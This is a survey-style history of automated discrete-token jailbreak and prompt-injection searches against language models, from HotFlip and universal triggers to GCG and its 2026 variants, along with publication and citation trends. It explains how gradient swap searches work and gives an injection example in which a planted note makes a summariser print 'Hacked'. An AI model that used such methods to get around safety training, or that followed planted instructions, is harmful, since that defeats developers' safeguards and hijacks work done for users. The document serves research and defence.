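# Why automated discrete-token attacks on language models lost and regained attention

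## What discrete-token attacks are and how their standing changed

Discrete-token attacks are computer searches for short strings of text that make a language model produce an output of the attacker's choosing. The strings usually look like nonsense. A program finds them by replacing one fragment of text with another and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to the chosen output, so nobody needs to understand why the final string works. Researchers began applying the method to language models around 2019 but for some years had little success against chatbots. Interest surged in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. By 2025 several specialists considered such searches weaker than a skilled person writing attacks by hand. Interest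 later returned, partly because AI agents had begun to improve the searches.

### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a lay account of GCG by its inventors, Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens for models like Llama, a family whose weights Meta has published. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole phrase is the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

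An attacker picks a target phrase and tries to make it likely. The usual score is the token-forcing loss, the negative logarithm of the phrase's probability. For an input x and target tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − …

Suppose the target has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.5. The product is 0.05 and the loss is about 3.0. If replacing one input token raises the first probability to 0.4, the product becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.6. The model will still write something else most of the time, but the search can continue from this improved input.

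Most attacks use a gradient to decide which token to change. The gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. A program computes it by working backwards through the model's arithmetic, so the program needs the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

### Why text is harder to search than images

For images, the gradient is almost all an attacker needs. Pixels are numbers on a more or less continuous scale, so an attacker can change each one slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, recompute the gradient and repeat. Researchers commonly limited the change to 8/255 of the brightness range, which *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) gives as an example of the field's early, well-defined problems. With changes this small, the picture looks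 the same to a person, and the gradient predicts their effect on the model fairly well.

An attacker can't change a token slightly, because no token a user could type lies halfway between "cat" and "invoice". The attacker can only swap one token for another. The standard workaround represents each token as a row of zeros with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary, then computes the gradient as if fractional mixtures of tokens were possible. This gives an estimate of how every replacement at every position would affect the loss. But the estimate is only reliable for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so it can be badly wrong. The attacker therefore has to run the model on real candidates to find out which ones lower the loss. There are too many to try them all, since a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single swaps and roughly 10⁹⁰ different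 strings.

Researchers faced this obstacle from the start. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) gave it as the reason they could not apply computer vision methods directly to text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues met the same obstacle in June 2023. The text searches available then could not reliably break chatbots with safety training, but altered images easily broke models that also accepted pictures.

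Attack methods handle discreteness in different ways, and *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, sorts more than 30 earlier methods on this basis. GCG and its closest relatives use real tokens throughout. Other methods optimise fictitious mixtures of tokens and convert them to real tokens later. A mixture may work when its rounded version does not, so the search described in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) gradually forces each mixture towards a single token before the final conversion. A few methods, such as random search, use no gradients.

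### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and where attacks come from

Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One common technique is to collect people's preferences between answers and train the model towards the preferred ones. The researcher Javier Rando, in the essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), suggests thinking of the resulting refusals as a security feature and attacks on them as tests of it.

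A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else plants instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them while working for the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, NIST (2025), attributes this weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The terms are not always used this way. NIST also calls some attacks by the user "direct" prompt injection, and *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, not if it merely diverts the model from its task.

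A token search can be used for either a jailbreak or an injection. For a jailbreak, the target phrase is usually a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", because a model that has started an answer that way tends to finish it. For an injection, researchers often use a harmless word as the target. Token searches can also serve other goals. *Chatter Attack* (2026), for example, uses GCG to find text that makes a model consume excessive resources.

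Searches compete with two other sources of attacks. Suppose a model must summarise a news article, but an attacker controls the article's last line and wants the model to reply "Hacked" instead.

- A search program puts a row of exclamation marks on that line, swaps tokens one at a time, and stops when "Hacked" has become the likeliest reply. The line now reads as gibberish.
- A person writes a note claiming that every summary must begin with a verification step, and that the step consists of printing the word "Hacked". If the model ignores the note, the person thinks of another pretext.
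- A language-model attacker receives the goal, drafts a similar note, reads the summariser's reply and revises the draft, perhaps dozens of times, with no person involved.

The gibberish has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it a very low probability, and a filter can look for that, whereas the notes read like ordinary prose. The person and the language-model attacker also need only the target's replies. *Claudini* uses a language model too, but the model writes the search program and the search produces the wording, so the result is still a discrete-token attack.

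### Access, transfer and the success rate

An attacker's choice of method depends on how much of the model they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which come with probabilities at one level and as text alone at the other. A search can use probabilities to detect small improvements long before the reply changes, which it mostly cannot do from text alone.

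An attacker who lacks access to a model's weights can optimise a string on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try the same string on the closed model. NIST considers this method, called transfer, a feasible way to attack systems that companies offer only as an online service. Its reliability has been disputed since 2023.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that pass a stated test, and the rate can depend as much on the test as on the attack. Wallace and colleagues, attacking a question-answering model, counted only exact matches with the target answer. Early jailbreak studies often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase like "I'm sorry". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of GCG attacks on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a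 success rate of 93.3% when scored by refusal phrases, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were actually harmful. Model judges also make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool the judge along with the target model. A target output such as "Hacked" avoids most of these problems because researchers can simply check whether the reply contains the word.

### Timeline and three meanings of attention

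*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), which proposes its own GCG variant, traces discrete-token attacks from the 2019 triggers through GCG to the variants of 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Phase | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | First interest | Wallace and colleagues publish universal triggers, strings that work on many inputs |
| 2020 to June 2023 | Ebb | Carlini and colleagues, at the end of the period, call the problem understudied |
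| July 2023 | Surge | Zou and colleagues publish GCG |
| 2024 | Loss of standing | Researchers set automated searches against human attackers |
| February 2025 | Loss of standing | Rando and colleagues publish their critique of attack research |
| April 2025 | Loss of standing | Rando's essay asks for fewer jailbreak papers |
| August 2025 | Revival | Tan and colleagues announce a "resurgence" of GCG |
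| October 2025 | Loss of standing | Nasr and colleagues advise against relying on gradient-based attacks |
| March 2026 | Revival | *Claudini* introduces searches that AI agents designed |
| September to November 2026 | Revival | *Breadth Beats Depth* and *Chatter Attack* build on GCG |

The phases overlap in late 2025 because "attention" can mean different things. It can mean the number of papers, or trust in the method as the strongest available test, so that surviving the search gives some confidence in a defence. It can also mean use by people who attack deployed systems or test them for a living.

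These can change independently. The resurgence Tan and colleagues described was in research on GCG, and their abstract mentions the method's "scalability limits". Two months later, Nasr and colleagues called current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work on readable text. Researchers can also use an attack routinely without trusting it. Rando's essay notes that the field still measures robustness with the original GCG and ignores its improved successors. Nasr and colleagues similarly complain that defence papers run GCG unmodified, with little compute, and report that the defence held. *Claudini* argues that no defence is credible until it has survived attacks that agents have tuned against it. But it expects little serious misuse in practice, partly because its attacks need gradient access to the target.

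### Four proposed drivers

Four explanations recur for the rise and fall in interest: access to models, defences, computing requirements and researchers' incentives. Each implies a different pattern in the record.

Gradient searches need access to a model's weights. Zou and colleagues developed their strings on open-weight chatbots, and providers of closed models can make attacks harder still by withholding output probabilities, which NIST lists as a mitigation. If access is the main driver of interest in these attacks, interest should rise whenever a developer releases the weights of a model with serious safety training. At least one case suggests this happens. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Tan and colleagues attacked it with GCG that same month.

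Defences could either reduce or increase interest in discrete-token attacks. Better refusal training, or a filter that catches gibberish, makes token searches fail, so researchers turn to fluent attacks. But anyone who proposes a defence also needs an attack to test it with, and a defence with a strong reputation is an attractive target. *Claudini* tried its algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. If defences have both effects, interest should fall as they improve and recover when someone needs to test them.

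One argument against discrete-token attacks is that they take a lot of compute, because a search runs the target model many times for each token it changes. Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and difficult to tune. The amount of compute matters relative to the alternatives, and PAIR, an early attack that used a language model as the attacker, has "twenty queries" in its paper's title. Researchers are still trying to reduce the compute that token searches need. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) trains a predictor to replace GCG's exact gradient calculation. Agents that do the tuning save researchers' time.

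Incentives concern what researchers gain from the work. GCG's inventors recall in their lay account that attacks on machine learning did not seem urgent while few models took input directly from the public, and that widely used chatbots changed this. In the essay, Rando criticizes the jailbreak research that followed, comparing it to the ImageNet competition, a contest in image recognition, because papers chase slightly higher success rates on weaknesses everybody already knows about. If that is right, papers should keep appearing even while trust in the method falls. A later version of the essay, on ICLR Blogposts, includes an objection from colleagues that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to something larger. Rando largely accepts this, but would rather see the effort go to more promising problems. The same version adds that evaluation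 is getting harder as AI systems become more closed. Access therefore probably affects incentives, since researchers who want reproducible results have good reason to stay with open-weight models, on which token searches work best.

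## What paper counts, citations and news coverage show

The publication record mostly supports Rando's view of incentives, because papers on token searches kept appearing in 2024 and 2025 while specialists were losing confidence in the method. Measured by the number of people writing about these attacks, attention probably didn't fall after 2023.

### New attack methods by year

The appendix of *Claudini* provides a convenient sample, the 33 earlier methods that the AI agents received as starting points. They range from the universal triggers of 2019 to two methods from 2026. The appendix gives each method a year, apparently that of the first preprint. The reference list often gives a later year because it cites the version published in a journal or at a conference. The table counts the methods by both years.

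| Year | Methods, by year in the appendix | Of these, labelled "discrete" | Methods, by year in the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| 2025 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| 2026 (part) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 21 | 33 |

Of the 12 methods without the "discrete" label, eight optimise mixtures of tokens and four use no gradients.

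The number of new methods fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 by the appendix's dates, but didn't fall by the reference list's. Other surveys also have to choose which dates to use. Mia and colleagues date MAC, a GCG variant that smooths the gradient over successive steps, to 2025, while the appendix dates it to 2024. The appendix's preprint dates show more accurately when the work happened, so researchers may well have rushed to develop new methods after GCG and then slowed down. Even by those dates, more new methods appeared in 2025 than in 2023, the year GCG came out.

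The sample has its own biases. *Claudini* needed methods that a program could run as plain optimisers of the token-forcing loss, which would explain why AmpleGCG is missing, since it trains a separate model to write new suffixes. *Breadth Beats Depth* names two more missing successors to GCG, DSN and GJO, both published in 2025. The sample also omits IRIS, a search that Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Adding DSN, GJO and IRIS would raise the 2025 figure in the last column from 11 to 14. The list's first version dates from March 2026, so it leaves out most of that year and probably some late papers from 2025.

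The zero for 2022 also depends partly on which papers were selected. The count leaves out *MINIMAL*, a 2022 paper that found universal triggers without the thousands of example texts earlier searches had needed. Including it brings the total for 2019 to 2022 to only four methods. The lull before GCG seems to reflect how few people had ever worked on the topic more than a loss of interest.

### GCG in the wider security literature

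A much larger collection gives a better idea of how widely researchers discuss GCG. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the attacks named in 932 papers on language-model security, dated from January 2023 to spring 2026. GCG appeared in 376 of them (40%), more than any other attack. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts, appeared in 259.

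The same collection has three papers from the first half of 2023, just before GCG, and 305 from the first half of 2026. The second figure is incomplete because the team consulted its source in April. The source is a database kept by Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools for language models, which doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues warn that the collection leans towards recent work. They also checked it against the references of an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers. The hundredfold increase is therefore probably an overestimate, but the database is very unlikely to be skewed enough to hide a decline.

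Totals also depend on what people count as an attack paper. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025. The Promptfoo collection, which focuses on attacks, has 627 papers from the same three years. Neither figure is specific to token searches.

Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of distinct attacks that aimed to get past a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74%, even as their number rose. The share that hijack an agent's tools grew from 5% to 16%. Token searches may also have grown in number while becoming a smaller share of jailbreak research. Iyer and colleagues file 67 distinct attacks under GCG and count 27 of them, about 40%, as new inventions. Among attacks in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, they count 40 of 57, about 70%, as new.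 They conclude that work on methods of generating attacks as a whole had moved from discovery to refinement.

Inconsistent naming makes these counts harder. The 376 papers refer to GCG in 29 different ways, which the team had to merge. The same name can also refer to two attacks, so a search for "I-GCG" would mix papers about both. *Claudini* uses "I-GCG" for a method by Qizhang Li and colleagues, while *Breadth Beats Depth* uses it for one by Xiaojun Jia and colleagues, which *Claudini* calls MC-GCG.

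### Citations

Citation indexes disagree too much for their totals to help. For the triggers paper by Wallace and colleagues, Crossref, an agency with which publishers register their articles, gave 236 citations, while Awesome LLM Papers, a public reading list, gives 597. Crossref can only count citations in reference lists that publishers have deposited with it. Much of this literature consists of preprints on arXiv, which registers them with a different agency, DataCite, and this may explain much of the gap.

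Citation counts for GCG disagree even more. The same reading list gives Zou and colleagues only 112 citations, a fifth as many as it gives the triggers paper. That figure can't be current, because Iyer and colleagues found more than three times that many papers naming GCG in one collection. Another index, devoted to language-model security, lists 890 citations for Zou and colleagues, a number entered by hand in April 2026. In their lay account, Zou and colleagues report more than 400 citations in less than a year.

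None of these figures is a yearly series, and combining them into one could mislead. If the 400 citations are taken as the total for July 2024 and the 890 as the total for April 2026, the paper gained about 33 citations a month in its first year and about 23 a month afterwards. That apparent fall of nearly a third could easily be an artefact, because the two totals come from different sources, and citation indexes differ by more than a factor of two on the triggers paper.

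Citation counts also don't distinguish between reasons for citing a paper. The GCG paper introduced AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that became a standard test, so researchers who never run a token search cite the paper for its data. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites it both for AdvBench and for GCG, which it compares with its own attack. Iyer and colleagues' count is more informative because it covers papers that name GCG as an attack, but it still counts a passing mention in a literature review the same as months of work on the algorithm.

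### News coverage and competitions

The burst of public attention began on 27 July 2023, when Zou and colleagues posted their paper. That day the software developer Simon Willison reported in a short blog post, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that he had tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and it had worked. Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers' university, promoted the result in *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, which presented it as a simple and effective method of attack. The New York Times also covered the work.

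Gray Swan, the AI security company that hosts the lay account, describes what followed as "a gold rush of research" into jailbreaks and defences. The company is not neutral, since its founders include Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, three of the paper's six authors, and it has a commercial interest in people worrying about such attacks. Still, its description fits the jump from 4 to 17 new methods in *Claudini*'s appendix.

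Press coverage is a poor guide to research interest after July 2023. Newspapers covered the attacks that month because a computer-generated string of gibberish could bypass the safeguards of a chatbot that millions of people used. A slightly faster way of finding such strings is much less newsworthy, however many researchers are working on it. Even if there were no headlines at all in 2024, that would be weak evidence that researchers had lost interest.

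Competitions are also poor evidence of demand for token searches in particular. Iyer and colleagues cite HackAPrompt, a worldwide "prompt hacking" contest whose organisers published their results in 2023, and *Claudini* cites a large public contest from 2026 in injecting instructions into AI agents. Both show wide interest in attacking language models, but they covered prompt attacks in general. The author list of the 2026 contest's paper is suggestive, though, because it includes Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, three of GCG's inventors, who were by then also studying attacks submitted by the public.

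### The variants of 2026

New relatives of GCG have continued to appear throughout 2026, at conferences and as preprints:

- TAO-Attack, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, first pushes the model away from refusals and then penalises answers that only look harmful.
- SlotGCG, at the same conference, uses the model's attention to choose where in a request to insert the tokens.
- *TACS* (2026), from August, changes how the search selects among candidate suffixes.
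- Breadth-oriented search, which *Breadth Beats Depth* introduced in September, runs many short searches and continues the most promising ones.
- ECHO, from October, edits whole words and scores the harmfulness of the model's reply, without gradients or a target phrase.

ECHO is closer to a competitor of GCG than a variant. Wu and colleagues argue that GCG and related attacks optimize for the wrong goal, since a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and then say nothing useful. However, a count of papers that name GCG treats papers that criticize it the same as papers that build on it.

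The other four mostly alter one part of GCG. This produces a steady supply of papers, because each part of the algorithm is a possible subject and each published variant is a new baseline to beat. For example, *Breadth Beats Depth* adds its procedure to three existing attacks (GCG, Jia and colleagues' I-GCG, and GJO) and compares each with and without the addition. The average success rate on other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7% for GCG, and by similar or slightly smaller amounts for the other two. Results like these can justify a paper whether or not anyone outside the field would choose the attack. Rando and others have argued publicly about whether such papers are worth writing.

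### A loss of standing during a period of growth

The "loss of standing" in 2024 and 2025 therefore happened while the literature was growing. The *Claudini* sample includes at least seven new methods from 2025, or 11 if counted by publication date, and that was the year both Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues published their criticisms. If the number of new methods dipped, it dipped only slightly, from the highest level it had reached.

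Part of the growth reflects the expansion of research on language models. In a growing field, a method can gain papers every year even if a typical researcher is becoming less likely to choose it. The 40% share in Iyer and colleagues' collection is therefore more impressive than the rise in raw numbers, but it covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the share was rising or falling by the end.

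The counts also don't show what researchers think of GCG. Each of the weak defence tests that Nasr and colleagues criticise adds one to the number of papers using GCG, whether the researchers chose it because they consider it a demanding test, because reviewers expect to see it, or because it's easy to beat. Companies that test their models with token searches but publish nothing aren't counted. Paper counts can show when the rush that followed July 2023 happened and roughly how large it was, but not whether researchers kept using GCG because it was the best attack available or because everyone else was using it.

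## Experiments before GCG, 2017 to June 2023

Researchers had developed most of GCG's parts by early 2023, usually to study text classifiers and datasets. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the elements of their attack already existed "in very similar forms". The earlier searches worked well against the models available at the time. But when Carlini and colleagues tried two of the best on a chatbot with safety training in June 2023, both nearly always failed, which could mean either that the chatbot was robust or that the searches were weak.

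### HotFlip and the swap formula

The calculation behind most token searches comes from an attack on a model that sorted news articles into four subjects. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for the single-character change most likely to make the model choose the wrong subject. They estimated the effects of all possible changes from one gradient, instead of running the model once for each change.

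The same estimate works for whole tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate replacement has embedding e′, then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The formula assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from e to e′. A program gets the gradient by running the model once forwards and once backwards, and then scoring each candidate takes only a short sum. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula for rows that are all zeros except for a single one, and Wallace and colleagues later wrote it for embeddings. The two versions give the same number, because multiplying such a row by the model's table of embeddings picks out one token's embedding.

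For example, suppose an attacker wants a model to reply "Hacked" and the loss is currently 3.0. The token at one position has the embedding (1, 1), the gradient there is (0.5, −1), and the attacker is considering three replacements. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.)

| Candidate | Embedding | e′ − e | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Loss when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
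| river | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| lamp | (0, 1.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| spoon | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 + 1 = +1.0 | 4.0 | not run |

Relying on the estimates alone would mean choosing "river", which makes the loss worse. The embedding of "river" is the furthest from the current token's, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss far away. So the program runs the model on the two candidates with the best estimates and keeps "lamp". This saves only one run here, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing only the best 100 candidates saves 31,900 runs.

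HotFlip worked very well on characters. By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. The changes barely affected people's ability to sort the articles, with median accuracy falling from 87.5% to 85.7%. The attack was also fast enough for Ebrahimi and colleagues to use during training, which cut the attack's later success rate from 98% to 69%.

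HotFlip did much worse when it replaced words instead of characters. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so a classifier that changes its answer too has not made a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. They could then create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had judged correctly.

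### Universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by leaving the original text alone and adding tokens to it. They also looked for one string that would work on every input, since an attacker could then publish the string for anyone to use, without needing access to the target. Their search works like this:

1. Choose a length for the trigger and fill it with a repeated word, such as "the".
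2. Add the trigger to a batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss for the target answer, averaged over the batch.
3. Use the swap formula to rank every token in the vocabulary at each position, and keep the best few.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, running the model on the candidates and keeping the combinations with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

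Averaging over a batch makes the trigger universal, because a swap that helps with only one example has little effect on the average.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked classifiers. On a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, a three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had excluded words that express an opinion, so the trigger couldn't simply state a negative one. They then attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding one word reduced accuracy from 89.94% (the average of three models) to 0.55%. The search had used only two of the three models, yet the third lost the most accuracy. On contradictory pairs, the triggers lowered accuracy by only 8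 to 19 percentage points.

The next target was BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The trigger contained the attacker's chosen answer, and the search picked the words around it. For "why" questions in SQuAD, a standard set of such questions, the chosen answer was a violent phrase. The trigger succeeded on 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions on BiDAF itself, and on 49.7% when transferred to a version of the model with different word representations, known as ELMo. Wallace and colleagues then deleted tokens from the trigger while querying the ELMo model to see which deletions helped. The best shortened version reached 72.9% on that model, which is the source of the 72% reported in the paper's abstract. The attacker therefore needed feedback from the second model, though not its gradients. Results for other questions varied widely,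 and the shortened trigger for "who" questions worked only 9.5% of the time.

The last target was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made GPT-2 more likely to produce them. They read 100 samples generated after this trigger and found explicitly racist statements in 63. The trigger included a word for a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. The same trigger led to explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times the size. The experiment showed that a few odd tokens could steer a model towards a subject. It didn't test whether they could overcome refusal training, because GPT-2 had none.

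Wallace and colleagues also used their attacks to analyse models and datasets. A string that works on any input must exploit something general about the model. In SNLI, the trigger words were among those most strongly associated with particular labels in the dataset. Three words taken straight from a ranking of these associations, without any search, each reduced a model's accuracy to below 4% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The models had learned to react to individual words instead of comparing the sentences. When each SQuAD question was reduced to its first word, such as "who?", the triggers worked on 96% to 100% of questions. This suggests that the model was mostly selecting a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date.

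### AutoPrompt

A year later, some of the same researchers used the search in *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) to measure what models such as BERT had learned from their training text. BERT fills in blanks, so a researcher can test it with sentences like "Obama was born in ___". But a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was poorly worded. Each prompt therefore gives a lower bound on what the model has learned, and a better prompt can raise it.

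AutoPrompt finds its prompts with almost the same algorithm as the triggers, but it raises the probability of correct answers. To test whether BERT knows which instrument a musician plays, the program puts the musician's name first, then five or seven trigger tokens, then the blank. At each step it picks one trigger position, ranks the whole vocabulary with the swap formula, runs the model on the best candidates and keeps the winner. (GCG differs mainly in comparing swaps at all positions in each step.)

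The resulting prompts were mostly gibberish, but they worked better than sensible ones. BERT's first answer was correct for 43.3% of facts with these prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompts that earlier researchers had extracted from Wikipedia or paraphrased, and 31.1% with handwritten prompts. On film reviews, the related model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with a prompt found by search and 85.2% with a handwritten one.

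The search might put knowledge into the prompt instead of drawing it out of the model. It learns from up to 1,000 known facts for each type of question, so it could learn which answers are common. Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and the training answers from the prompts to prevent the most obvious form of this, but they acknowledge that when one answer dominates the training data, the prompts often just make that answer more likely.

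They also note that the method needs labelled data, that its prompts are hard to interpret, and that the search is "sometimes brittle". Finding good settings for the film-review task took two days on eight graphics cards, even though the larger of the two models had only 355 million parameters.

### Why few researchers followed

Few people took up token searches after these two promising papers. There are four plausible explanations, some better documented than others in the papers of the period.

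The best documented reason is a preference for attacks that read naturally. Before universal triggers appeared, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argued that practical attacks should preserve grammar and meaning, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot errors. This idea came from research on images, where an adversarial picture was supposed to look unchanged. Many researchers responded by replacing words with synonyms, and they judged each other's attacks by the same standard. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues criticised two leading synonym attacks because 38% of their changes introduced grammatical errors.

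Universal triggers could not meet the standard of imperceptibility. Wallace and colleagues themselves suggested looking for grammatical triggers, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) did so to make attacks harder to detect. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues dismissed ordinary triggers as "very perceptible to a human observer". The standard lasted until GCG. In June 2023, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still said attacks must be imperceptible. Some researchers hold to the standard even now. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which is not the paper by Wallace and colleagues, makes the same complaint about the 2019 triggers and tries to generate natural ones.

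Guo and colleagues still used gradients, but they also aimed for fluent text. Their method, GBDA, stores a probability for every vocabulary token at each position in the text. These probabilities can change smoothly, so a program can adjust them with gradients. At each step, it uses Gumbel-softmax to draw samples that are close to single tokens but still allow it to compute a gradient. The loss penalizes improbable text and drift from the original meaning. Finally, the program draws real tokens from the probabilities until one version fools the model. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for a leading word-substitution attack. Research on gradient attacks therefore continued, but it addressed a harder problem than finding any string that works.

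Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) questioned whether this problem was worth solving. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, they complained that researchers were confusing security with other goals, and urged them to consider what real attackers want. Chatbots later made this point hard to ignore. As Carlini and colleagues point out, someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to hide the attack from the user, because they are the user. Researchers neglected gibberish before 2023 because they preferred fluent text, and they could become interested in it so quickly afterwards because jailbreaks didn't need to be fluent.

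Soft prompts are another well-documented reason that discrete-token search lost attention, but only among people who wanted AutoPrompt's benefits. A soft prompt is a set of adjustable embeddings placed before the input, which need not match any real token. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) considered searching for better instructions in real tokens, noted that "discrete optimization is computationally challenging", and optimised continuous vectors instead. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) pointed out that AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts but fell short of retraining the model. Their soft prompts closed that gap for a model with 11 billion parameters. The guide *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) also presented soft prompts as the answer to discrete optimisation becoming impractical with many training examples.

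Soft prompts would not have helped an attacker, who can type only real tokens into someone else's chatbot. But AutoPrompt had given people outside security a reason to improve token searches, and soft prompts removed much of that reason.

There is weaker evidence that hosted services put researchers off. From 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service, which gave outsiders no gradients. Perez, Huang and colleagues designed the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) to work without white-box access. They had a language model write test questions for a chatbot, and another model judge whether the replies were offensive. But they worked at DeepMind, which owned the chatbot, so lack of access can't have been the reason for this design. They wanted a method that would work with many different models and classifiers.

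Perez and colleagues gave a clearer reason for not using token searches. They wanted questions like those real users might ask, rather than the "nonsensical character sequences" that gradient searches produce. Their approach also scaled well to half a million generated questions, which drew more than 18,000 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Further training of the model that wrote the questions raised the rate above 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", so the increase came largely from one kind of question.

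Researchers without access to GPT-3 could still attack GPT-2 and other open-weight models, and some did. The lack of access probably made token searches seem less relevant to the most impressive systems, but there is little direct evidence that it made anyone abandon them.

The remaining explanation is that models had no refusals to defeat. There is good evidence that they had none. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested five language models and found that each had at least a roughly even chance of producing something toxic when it continued a harmless opening repeatedly. If a model does that without being attacked, a long search for a string that makes it do so proves little. By 2022, developers had begun to train models to be harmless. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the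 three other types it tested showed no such trend. Anthropic tested the models by collecting 38,961 attacks from people.

The link between this and the lack of interest in token searches is an inference, since researchers rarely write papers explaining why they didn't study something. It is a reasonable one, because interest surged soon after chatbots that refuse requests became popular and developers released the weights of some of them.

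### ARCA

The strongest search method of the period appeared just before this surge, and it was again meant for studying models. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, an algorithm to help developers find unexpected behaviour before releasing a model. ARCA can change the output as well as the prompt, so an auditor can search for any French prompt that the model continues in English, for instance, without specifying either text. ARCA found such pairs, but AutoPrompt found none.

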